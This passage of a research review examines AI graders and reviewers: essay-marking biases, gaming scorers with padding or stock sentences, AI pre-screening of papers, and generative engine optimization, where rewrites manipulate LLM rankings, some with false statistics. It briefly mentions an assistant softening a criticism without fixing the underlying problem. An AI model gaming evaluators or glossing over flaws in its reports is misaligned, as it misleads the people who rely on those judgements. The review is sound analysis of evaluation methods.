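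The open models' marks were closer to the middle of the scale than human marks. Essays that humans gave a 6 averaged 4.0 from the models, and essays that humans gave a 1 averaged 2.15. The models' marks also correlated less with essay length than human marks did (0.42 against 0.73). The typical model marked the shortest fifth of essays about half a point too high and the longest fifth almost 0.8 points too low. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, likewise found that models from the GPT and Llama families marked short or underdeveloped essays generously.

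*AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reports the opposite result for university essays. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities. All three models rewarded length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences more than human examiners did. They also marked the best essays too low and the worst too high, as the open models had.

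The two results on length may differ because of the human markers. A longer essay by a 12-year-old writing against the clock often contains more argument, whereas a university student can usually fill the word limit. Rangel and Davalos have some evidence for this. Across seven essay questions, the models' marks correlated with length to a similar degree on every question, while the correlation between human marks and length ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. The same padding could therefore raise a simulated evaluator's mark more than the real evaluator's in one course and less in another.

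Making the models agree better with humans can bring back e-rater's old weakness. After Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to set the scale, a formula based only on word count reached an agreement of 0.69, better than any of the 18 open models. Combining word count with the marks of the three best models gave 0.76. In one version of that combined formula, each doubling of the word count adds 0.96 points, enough to raise most essays by at least one mark if the LLMs' marks stay the same. Pupils who know about the formula can easily exploit it, although it is accurate for those who don't.

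### What happens when someone changes the essay

A correlation between length and marks cannot show whether adding words would raise a particular student's mark. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) measured the effect of changes directly by altering 545 test answers and having the automated scoring system score them again. The test is run by their employer, Acuity Insights, and asks students to explain in about 50 words how they would handle a situation such as a dispute between colleagues. An LLM checks each answer for signs of skills such as collaboration, and a regression turns these into a score from 1 to 5.

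| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Added sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Added summary of the situation | 3.12 |
| Added stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 3.28 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Repeating text, the most successful trick against the early e-rater, now lowered the score. In an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, it had raised the scores given by an older kind of neural network by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Adding a summary of the situation made answers 77% longer but didn't change the average score. Off-topic answers scored much lower, although only 35% of the answers moved to a different skill received the minimum score.

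Adding the stock sentence was the only change that worked, and it is the easiest for a coaching company to teach. The gain was small, at 0.17 points, but Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence, once per answer. A student with a simulated evaluator could try dozens and keep the one that scores highest.

This system may be unusually robust because its designers built it to ignore writing style. Random errors in up to 30% of characters barely affected its scores. A general-purpose LLM can be more sensitive to style. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, gave essays lower marks for informal language and non-native phrasing, while mathematics answers mostly kept near-perfect marks regardless of phrasing. The penalty is a quirk only if the marking scheme ignores formality, and some teachers do mark it.

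Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, give a reason to doubt that separate marks for grammar, vocabulary and argument show a student which skill to work on. They had an LLM damage good English-test answers in one respect at a time, such as grammar. By comparing the original and damaged answers, they found the pattern of activity inside a marking model that went with each criterion, then adjusted the activity along one pattern at a time. When an answer had damaged grammar, adjusting the grammar pattern moved the score only about 2% more than adjusting another, such as vocabulary. The 25 models were small and had no training in following instructions, so commercial chatbots may do better. Human markers also let a general impression influence their separate marks.

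### Whether markers favour AI-written essays

If AI markers preferred AI prose, a student could gain marks by letting the assistant rewrite the essay, but the evidence for such a preference is mixed. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which LLM markers rated GPT-written text more favourably than human writing. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave human-written and AI-written physics essays almost the same average, 66.2 and 66.4, but AI markers gave the AI-written essays lower marks than the human-written ones under nearly all conditions. The preference probably depends on the models and the task.

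Readers may mark down writing they suspect is AI-generated. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), admissions staff gave markedly lower ratings to essays they considered very likely AI-generated. Weaker essays may also look more like AI writing, so suspicion may not explain the whole difference. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, disagreed with about 30% of the staff's judgements. If an assistant polishes an applicant's essay for a simulated evaluator, a human reader who notices the polish could therefore give it a lower rating.

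### A better draft or a better writer

ai@cam, the Cambridge programme behind the psychology study, reports that many students ask LLMs for feedback on essays, including when the stakes are high. A tool such as Grammarly's AI Grader can raise the predicted grade of the essay on the screen. That gain may come from improvement or tailoring, and in either case the student may have learned nothing, particularly if the assistant made the changes. Separating these possibilities takes two comparisons, one between markers and one between pieces of writing.

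| | Same program marks it | Independent experts mark it |
|---|---|---|
| The revised essay | Gain may be improvement, tailoring or luck | Gain suggests a better essay |
| A later essay, written without help | Gain may be skill or knowledge of the program's quirks | Gain suggests a better writer |

Studies of older feedback programs mostly measured the revised essay. Stevenson and Phakiti reviewed this research in *The effects of computer-generated feedback on the quality of writing* (2014). They found modest evidence that the programs improved the texts students wrote with them, but little evidence that the benefit carried over to students' writing in general.

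In *Does Automated Feedback Help Students Learn to Write?*, Kellogg, Whiteford and Quinlan (2010) tested whether the benefits of feedback carried over to a later essay. College students wrote practice essays and received feedback on all, some or none of them from Criterion, ETS's classroom version of e-rater. They then wrote one more essay without feedback. Students who had received feedback every time made fewer errors of grammar, usage, mechanics and style in the last essay, but its overall quality was no better. They had learned from the feedback in areas where a program can identify a definite fault.

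Chatbots can do far more of the work than scoring programs, which may leave the student less to practise. In *Beware of metacognitive laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 117 university students to revise an essay with ChatGPT, a human expert, writing-analysis tools or no extra help. The ChatGPT group's essays improved the most, but the group did no better than the others on tests of what they had learned about the topic and whether they could apply it elsewhere. Because the tests covered only the topic, the students could still have learned something about writing.

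*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practiced math problems with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than the control group, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A second version, which gave hints designed by teachers and withheld answers, raised practice results by 127% and left exam results about the same as the control group's.

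The comparison with pre-screening is imperfect. A student who reads a simulated evaluator's criticism and rewrites the essay alone is practising, perhaps more than one who hands in a first draft. A student who gives the criticism to an assistant and accepts its changes is more like the mathematics students who copied answers.

Perelman argues that coaching students for a scoring program makes them better at taking tests but not at writing. He also argues that schools would teach padding and pretentious vocabulary if programs marked the important tests. He offers no experiment on students' later writing. The best evidence that coaching can raise scores without improving the skill being tested comes from research on ordinary school tests.

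### Score inflation in school tests

Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, has spent decades studying score inflation, in which test scores rise more than students' knowledge does. He compares gains on the test that teachers prepare students for with gains on another test of the same subject.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) describes a large American school district that had used the same commercial mathematics test for years and then replaced it with a competitor's. Third-graders' average score fell by about half a school year, then climbed back to roughly the old level over the next four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, and the average was about half a school year lower than when the district had last used it.

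A harder new test or a stricter scale cannot fully explain the initial fall, because students who later took the old test did worse on it than their predecessors had. Scores were high on whichever test the district was using, which means that much of the apparent progress consisted of learning that test.

In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1998) found the same pattern across a whole state. Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools based on their results on the state's own test. In mathematics, gains on that test were roughly four times as large as the state's gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that schools have little reason to prepare for.

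The second test is like a held-out evaluator. Suppose scores rise by 10 points on the familiar test and by 3 on the second, measured on the same scale. Better mathematics should raise both scores, while knowing how the familiar test words its questions helps only on that test. So about 7 of the 10 points are specific to the familiar test. Some of the other 3 may also come from tailoring if the tests share quirks, such as rewarding students who eliminate unlikely multiple-choice answers.

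The comparison can also make real learning look like score inflation. If the familiar test covers fractions and the other one doesn't, a class that has learned fractions will show a gap that looks like inflation. The two tests need to measure the same skills in different ways. For essays, that means using independent markers who apply the same marking scheme but whom the student hasn't practised against.

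### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tested what students learn from checking drafts against a simulation of their own instructor, though such a trial would be fairly simple to design. The feedback programs applied general standards, the chatbots in the learning experiments did not imitate a particular marker, and the students Koretz studied were preparing for tests.

Researchers would randomly assign students to three groups for a term. The first would revise essays using comments and predicted grades from a model of the instructor. The second would get the same kind of help from a model that applied the marking scheme without imitating anyone, and the third would spend the same time revising without AI. Some weeks later, every student would write a new essay on an unfamiliar question in a supervised room, without AI. The instructor, independent experts and the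 model of the instructor would each mark these essays without knowing which group each student had been in.

If the first group did better with all the markers, the students would probably have become better writers. If they did better only with the instructor and the simulated instructor, they would have learned that instructor's preferences. If they did better only with the simulated instructor, they would have learned its quirks. The second outcome would be hard to judge, because writing for a particular reader is a skill and some of an instructor's preferences are the standards of the discipline.

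The trial would need about 390 students in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between them. Adjusting for marks on an essay from the start of term would cut that to about 250 per group, if those marks had a correlation of 0.6 with the final marks. A single course rarely has that many students, so several instructors would have to take part, each with their own model.

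## When pre-screening improves the work

Pre-screening is most clearly useful when it finds a mistake that the author can confirm and correct. In a small trial reported in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026), AI models checked a few dozen published mathematics papers and flagged a mistake in five. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, examined each flag and found that all five mistakes were real. Some of the flags gave counterexamples to published theorems. A mathematician may need only minutes to confirm a chatbot's argument that a lemma fails for n = 2, but weeks to verify all of a paper's proofs.

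An author who runs the same check on a draft and corrects the errors it finds has improved the paper, whether or not its predicted score rises. This is true even though AI reviewers will also raise their scores for rewording alone.

### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which ICLR offered its authors in 2026, does this kind of checking on a large scale. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) explains why PAT does more than give each paper to a model and ask for errors. Checking a long proof can take more reasoning than a model can fit into one response. Asking many times finds more errors but also produces more false alarms. If each attempt lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, ten attempts leave the author with about 100 items to sift for a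 single serious error.

PAT first divides the paper into segments by theme, such as theory or experiments, and assigns more computing power to the dense ones. Each reviewing agent then checks one segment, with the whole paper available for reference. The agents look for logical errors in proofs, and for confounding factors and missing comparisons in experiments. A final agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch any papers or theorems that the reviewing agents invented. The result is a list of errors and suggestions, with no score or ranking.

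Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 published papers in mathematics and computer science that contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs, each of which had led to a correction or retraction. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Google model that PAT runs on, found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and PAT found 26 (89.7%). This is a gain of 34 percentage points, though the researchers call it a 34% improvement. One of the ten extra errors was in a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in mathematical analysis. The single call accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

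The test measured how many known errors each method found, but not how many correct statements PAT flagged as wrong, so an author can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect. The web search may also have helped more than it would with a new draft, since a published correction or retraction can reveal where the error is.

### What authors reported

Google ran pilots with two computer science conferences, STOC (the Symposium on Theory of Computing) in November 2025 and ICML in January 2026. Between them, PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions before the deadlines. Jayaram and colleagues give these survey results:

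| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Improved the paper's clarity or readability | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found substantial gaps in theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Led to new experiments | not reported | 31% |

The satisfaction figures are the weakest evidence in the table. An earlier account of the ICML pilot, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues), reports 869 responses, with only 73.3% of respondents finding the feedback very or mostly helpful. It does not explain the difference. The pilot covered about 4,500 papers, so there was fewer than one response for every five papers, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer.

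How authors acted on the feedback is more informative. Among authors whose ICML papers contained theory, 35.4% said PAT had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Among authors whose papers had experiments, 31% said they ran new ones because of the feedback. People rarely spend that much time before a deadline on a criticism they think is wrong. One author in the pilots described an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it meant changing seven or eight pages. Still, neither pilot had a comparison group or had independent experts judge whether the revised papers were better.

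More than a third of the ICML respondents did not describe the feedback as mostly factual, yet nearly all would use the tool again. In *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) say that STOC authors filtered out the false claims because they were experts in their fields. That is plausible for a professor checking a comment on their own proof, but a first-year student might spend a week on a false alarm or damage a correct argument by trying to fix it.

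The pilots also left out repeated scoring, the part of the loop that most encourages tailoring. PAT gives no score, and at ICML it ran once per paper, so authors could not keep trying versions until a score rose. Its success is therefore weak evidence for tools that allow this. Jayaram and colleagues also warn that reviewers may have to work harder to tell weak papers from good ones if authors use AI to remove the obvious flaws.

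### AI reviews compared with paid experts

Authors also want advice on matters such as framing and the choice of methods. King and Worthington compared AI and human advice of this kind on 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before authors submit them to journals. The sample included 134 human reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their human review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed every paper twice, first with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, then with a specially written prompt and web search.

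GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, lists seven areas of comparison: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times. In the overall and by-area results that King and Worthington report, the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs.

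An AI judge might just prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington also recruited three former editors of leading journals, who judged ten pairs of reviews each. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI model. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the AI reviews kept their advantage over human reviews of similar length and over human reviews rewritten in an AI style. The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers as the human reviews did, and cited no invented sources.

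*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several objections to the study. Critics say that almost all the papers were quantitative, that an LLM devised the areas of comparison, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The last objection matters most for an author deciding which advice to follow, because an editor from another field can see that a review is thorough and constructive but may not know whether its criticisms are right.

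In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, each in a subfield they knew. On average, the scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer correct, compared with 79.1% for the worst human reviewer and 81.9% to 86.2% for three AI reviewers from late 2025. But when the AI criticisms were correct, they were more often important. For GPT-5.2, 60.0% of criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer. The other two models were about level with the best human on this measure.

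The instructions limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average. This limit may have helped the AI, because a reviewer who can make only five points will probably leave out the weakest ones. Kim and colleagues instead consider it a stricter test for the AI.

About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review, and specialists judged 82% of those correct. Fixing a problem that no human reviewer would have raised improves the paper, even though it may not improve its chances of acceptance. An author who follows only the comments that raise a predicted score could easily skip that fix.

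Neither study followed the papers through revision, and King and Worthington say they did not measure how much later revisions improved the papers. Better advice should lead to better papers on average, but only if authors can recognise it and have the time and money to act on it.

### Fewer detectable errors in recent mathematics

If many authors now check their drafts with AI, new papers should contain fewer errors than old ones. An October 2026 study for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, found a change in that direction. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, summarises it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, extracted the main theorems from arXiv papers and searched for counterexamples. The study then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. The counts below are calculated from the published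 percentages.

| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.7%) | 83 (60.6%) |
| Gap in the literal statement, though the intent is clear | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Major error in a central claim | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |

Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Colleagues had said privately that they now do this before posting their papers.

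The fall in major errors is less certain because only two recent papers had one. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and one more major error among the recent papers would have raised that above the usual 5% threshold. The true recent rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.2%. The rest of the table is much stronger evidence of a change. The share of papers with no counterexample rose by 25 percentage points, which is far too large a rise to be due to chance with samples of this size.

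The cause of the change is less clear. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged some use of AI, and Gehrunger notes that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. This probably doesn't explain the whole change. If the checker could not detect any errors in a quarter of the recent papers, and the rest were like the earlier ones, the share with no counterexample would have risen to about 52%, not the actual 61%. To reach 61%, the checker would have to be unable to detect errors in about 39% of the papers, which is possible if many authors did not disclose their use of AI. AI-written arguments might also contain fewer errors.

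The size of the improvement is uncertain even if Gehrunger's explanation is right, because an AI checker will find few errors in papers already cleaned with a similar one. Suppose 100 papers each contain a major error, and a checker can find 60 of them. If the authors use it and fix all 60, 40 errors remain. A researcher who then runs the same checker will find none and may conclude that the problem has disappeared. A second checker that also finds 60% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, would find 24 of the remaining 40. It would have found 60 before the fixes, so its count falls by 60%, which matches the true reduction in errors.

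AI checkers probably lie between these two cases. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The MathArena figures may therefore overstate how far errors have fallen, although any errors that authors confirmed and fixed are gone. A better estimate would require recording which authors had run a check first and looking for the remaining errors by another method, such as having specialists read a sample of the proofs.

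### Circular evidence from AiraXiv

AiraXiv is an open-access site where AI reviewers assess papers and authors can post improved versions. *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site handled the 114 submissions to ICAIS 2025, a conference about AI systems that do research. Three AI reviewers assessed each paper, and a human expert made the final decision. Authors revised 22 of the papers (about 19%) during the conference period. The revised versions generally had higher median AI scores than the originals, and Pan and colleagues conclude that quality improved.

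This reasoning is circular, because AI reviewers supplied both the advice and the evidence that following it had worked. The higher scores could reflect improvement or tailoring to the AI reviewers. They could also reflect regression to the mean if authors with disappointing scores were the most likely to revise.

Pan and colleagues also found that AI scores predicted the experts' decisions moderately well, with an AUC of 0.78. That supports using the scores to separate strong papers from weak ones, but evaluators that agree on which papers are strong can still disagree on whether a revision improved a particular paper. Experts could have provided independent evidence by comparing the two versions blind.

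### Faults an author can check

An author can use a counterexample without trusting the model that found it. Even if the model has strong quirks or found the counterexample by luck, the author can work through the algebra and see whether the theorem fails. But the author has to take a predicted score of 6 on trust until the real reviewers respond, and even then a single result is weak evidence of whether the prediction was sound. A judgement that a paper is important is even harder to verify, since experts may disagree about it for years.

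Many comments fall between these extremes. An author can quickly see that a paper has no control group but may need a specialist to judge whether that matters. If the evaluator says a result is not new and names the earlier paper, the author can easily check, but confirming that a result is new would require a search of the whole literature.

Kim and colleagues had two specialists independently rate 908 of the criticisms, which partially tests the distinction. The specialists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but on how significant it was only 59.9% of the time. Part of that gap is due to the scales, since correctness had two options and significance had three. With one common correction for chance agreement, the specialists agreed much more about correctness than significance (0.82 against 0.44), but with another, their agreement was similar for both (0.28 and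 0.31). The data are therefore consistent with significance being more subjective but don't establish it.

*Can AI Judge Study Quality?* (Spichak, 2026) describes reactions to two AI tools for biologists. Christian Rudolph, who studies DNA replication, uploaded a manuscript to one then called Paper Wizard. It found a gap and suggested further experiments. Rudolph did them and credits them with improving the published paper. Some of the tools' other suggestions made no sense, but he could ignore them.

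The second tool came from q.e.d Science, which used an AI-generated quality score to publish a ranking of the top 1% of recent preprints. Sina Booeshaghi, a researcher at Berkeley, argued that the company had not shown that the score measures quality and criticised it for withholding the code. The company replied that it had asked experts about 100 papers on which its score and the journal of publication disagreed. The experts reached a confident view on 70 and agreed with the score more than 64% of the time. This is some evidence for the score, but the experts sided with the journal in about a third of those cases, and a biologist with a low score can't tell whether their own paper is one of them.

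A report that finds no errors is as hard to verify as a score. PAT missed three of the 29 known errors, and Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI overlooked in the papers where it found nothing. Some methods also can't detect certain kinds of errors. For example, a search for counterexamples can't expose a faulty proof of a true theorem, and one mistake in Castillo-Ramirez's published work was a faulty proof of a theorem that still seems to be true.

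The author also has to check the assistant's revisions, because it may respond to a valid criticism by describing the problem more gently instead of fixing it, like the revision that presented two datasets as "complementary" instead of adding a third. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a tool that makes some of this checking easier by matching each claim in a paper with the evidence that should support it and rerunning some of the experiments. Rewording a paper can't change the result of an experiment, but correcting the experiment can, and rerunning it will show whether it did.

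### Authors with fewer colleagues to ask

A researcher at a leading university can usually ask several experts to read a draft. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) argues that AI feedback could be most useful to researchers without such colleagues. Journals are also more likely to reject their papers before peer review, so these researchers may not get comments from reviewers either.

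*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a large randomized trial that provides some support. The trial randomly divided 31,020 papers first posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024 into two groups. Authors in one group received an email with a private link to AI feedback on their paper, and the other group received nothing. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), the feedback raised the share of papers revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group, and the effect was larger for authors with less access to established feedback networks.

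The 12.55% increase is smaller than it sounds because it is relative. If 10% of papers in the control group were revised, about 11.3% would be revised in the other group. Some authors may never have opened the link, though, so the effect on those who read the feedback could be greater. The result also concerns how often authors revised, not whether the revisions improved their papers. Still, it shows that unsolicited AI comments led some authors to revise work they had already made public, and that authors with fewer people to ask responded more.

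Pre-screening can also help authors who write in a second language. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from 2020 that human reviewers rated the same scientific content lower when the English seemed non-native, though the experiment covered only abstracts. It also cites an observational study of the medical journal *Stroke*, in which submissions from non-English-speaking countries had lower acceptance rates even after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

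Removing non-native phrasing that is already clear tailors the paper to the evaluator, but it makes the result fairer because it brings the score closer to what the paper's content deserves.

Researchers in this position appear to be adopting the tools quickly. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports the trend in its title. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics articles and found that AI-assisted writing was associated with broader participation by researchers. This association does not show that AI help brought new people into the field, since newcomers may be more willing to use it.

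*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) warns that if AI helps everyone write in the same polished English, reviewers may come to expect it and judge other styles more harshly. Access to good models is also uneven. ICLR gave this as its reason for offering PAT free to any author with an account on its submission system, with one run per author and per paper. Authors who can pay for other tools can still check their drafts as often as they like.

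Scores may not help the same people as comments do. Booeshaghi found that African and South American research was significantly underrepresented in q.e.d Science's ranking, and another critic pointed to the prestigious American institutions near the top. The company's co-founder, Oded Rechavi, replied that such institutions have more money and more established researchers, and so are more likely to produce high-quality work. No one can tell from the ranking alone whether the score reflects better research or a preference for the way well-funded laboratories write. A researcher in Nairobi who gets a low score from such a tool can't tell either, but can check whether a control the tool says is missing really is missing.

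## What happens when many people tailor: search results and job applications

An author who revises a paper against a simulated evaluator usually competes with other authors for a limited number of places. As more of them revise this way, each gains less from it, and the evaluator loses evidence that used to distinguish strong work from weak.

In economics, a signal is a visible feature that helps an evaluator judge something hidden, such as a programmer's ability. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal works because strong candidates can produce it more easily than weak ones. A programmer who understands a job can explain in a few minutes how to do it, while one who doesn't would need much longer and will probably send a standard letter.

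Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are strong candidates. The numbers below are invented, but they illustrate what can happen when an AI assistant lets people customise a letter with almost no effort.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants who send a customised letter | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Weak applicants who send a customised letter | 8 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Chance that a customised letter comes from a strong applicant | 67% | 21% |
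| Chance that a generic letter comes from a strong applicant | 5% | 11% |

At first, an employer who reads only the 24 customised letters finds 16 strong applicants. Afterwards there are 91 such letters, and choosing among them is barely better than choosing at random from all applicants, which would find a strong one 20% of the time. An employer who notices this will give the letters less weight.

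Customising a letter no longer makes an applicant stand out, but not customising still hurts their chances. Only 11% of the few remaining generic letters come from strong applicants, so a strong applicant who refuses to use an assistant now looks worse than average.

### Pages written for search engines

Search companies have dealt with this problem since the 1990s. Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so site owners stuffed their pages with popular search terms. Google, founded in 1998, relied more on links, because people tend to link to pages they find useful. Site owners then bought links and built networks of sites that linked to one another. Google responded by updating its ranking formula, including with Panda in 2011, which targeted thin, mass-produced pages, and Penguin in 2012, which targeted artificial links. Each update made one kind of tailoring less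 profitable and gave site owners a reason to look for another.

For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues spent a year tracking what Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo returned for 7,392 product-review searches. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, which pay the site a commission on sales, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler text. When the search engines changed their ranking formulas, the results improved only temporarily.

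The study shows that heavily optimized pages rank well, but it doesn't show that optimization made them worse. Simple text can be good, and a site that earns commissions may have more money to spend on testing products. Controlled competitions can come closer to establishing cause and effect.

### Ranking competitions

Oren Kurland and Moshe Tennenholtz, at the Technion in Israel, and their colleagues study this contest on a small scale through ranking competitions, in which several authors write short documents for the same search query. A program ranks the documents by a formula the authors can't see. Everyone then sees the ranking and can revise for the next round. In the competitions described in *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), students could earn bonus points towards their course grades.

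Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, replaced the students with LLMs. They compared a student competition (15 games, each with four students and seven rounds) to LLM competitions (30 games and 30 rounds). Each LLM competition used several copies of one small model, such as Llama 3.1, each with a persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

In earlier competitions, students who lost had mostly copied the previous round's winner, and the LLMs seemed to do the same. In both kinds of competition, the top two documents became more alike over time. The difference between people and LLMs was small at first. Over seven rounds, about 3.8 of the four student documents stayed distinct, compared with 3.75 or 3.6 for Llama, depending on the prompt. The choice of model mattered more, since only about half of the documents stayed distinct when five copies of Google's Gemma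 2 competed.

The documents did not clearly get worse. Three raters judged whether each winning document was valid, stuffed with keywords or spam. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 raters considered the LLMs' documents valid, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for the students'. Quality ratings for the LLMs' documents fell slightly over the rounds in some competitions. But "valid" is a low standard. A reader who opens five search results gains little from the fifth if it repeats the first, even if all five are well written.

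Telling the LLMs not to copy preserved more distinct documents but slightly lowered quality and relevance ratings. Mordo and colleagues suggest that copying winners also spreads the features that made them relevant. Some of the convergence may therefore improve the documents.

They also report that the best player in each student game won 2.62 times as many rounds as an average player, compared with 1.4 times in the LLM games. Even among four equally good players, the luckiest would win about 1.8 times the average over seven rounds and 1.4 times over thirty. So some students were better at the game, while the LLM figure is about what luck would produce. When everyone has the same assistant, constant revision may give nobody a lasting advantage.

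### Getting cited in AI-generated answers

Many search engines now have an LLM read several pages and write an answer that cites some of them. Site owners want the answer to cite their page early and at length, and rewriting pages for this purpose is called generative engine optimization.

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) found in *GEO* that adding quotations to a page raised its position-adjusted word count by 22% on Perplexity, an AI search engine. This measure counts the words in the answer that cite the page and gives more weight to earlier ones. On a second measure, the best method produced a 37% gain.

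Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, found much weaker effects when they measured how many places a page's citation moved up. They used more than 1,900 questions and shopping requests in six subject areas. When GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain. The largest gain was 0.36 places, for retail products, from adding a summary for the LLM at the top of the page. This moved 26% of products up and 13% down, and left 61% where they were. No method worked when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers.

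The order in which the LLM received the pages mattered far more. Putting a retail product first raised its citation by an average of 2.77 places. Since the order usually comes from an ordinary search ranking, sites that already rank well keep a large advantage.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the earlier study to its use of word counts, because an LLM can write more about a page without citing it sooner. That explanation is plausible but not conclusive. The 22% gain was on a measure that accounts for position, although length alone can still raise it. The two studies also tested different systems and pages.

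More elaborate methods have since done better. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a word-count measure on which an unedited page scored about 20, an even share among five pages. The best single type of rewrite raised the score to 23.4. A model trained to choose combinations of rewrites based on each page and its competitors raised it to 32.6.

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested recent search systems with real web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six pages for each. All six described the same product at nearly the same price, but one had the original text and the other five had different rewrites. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok read and ranked the pages. The page rewritten with a method called CORE ranked first for 76.3% of brands with ChatGPT, 67.5% with Grok and 66.3% with Gemini, compared with the 16.7% expected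 by chance.

CORE resembles the pre-screening loop but uses an LLM's rankings instead of scores, and its last rounds used rankings from ChatGPT. Most of the advantage transferred to Gemini and Grok, which were not used in the revisions, but it did not transfer to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text without web access. Claude most often ranked the original first and gave CORE's version an average rank of 5.56 out of six.

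Because the six products were the same, CORE's high rankings can't reflect a better product, though some rewrites may have described it more clearly. Others contained false or unsupported numbers. An automatic check flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions for this, including all 80 from the method that adds statistics. The experiment gave the search systems links to the pages, so it tested how they ranked the pages, not whether they would have found them.

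### What happens as more sites optimize

Puerto and colleagues also had between one and ten competing pages adopt the same method. The adopters' average gain fell steadily towards zero as more pages adopted it. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because one page can move up a ranking only if another moves down.

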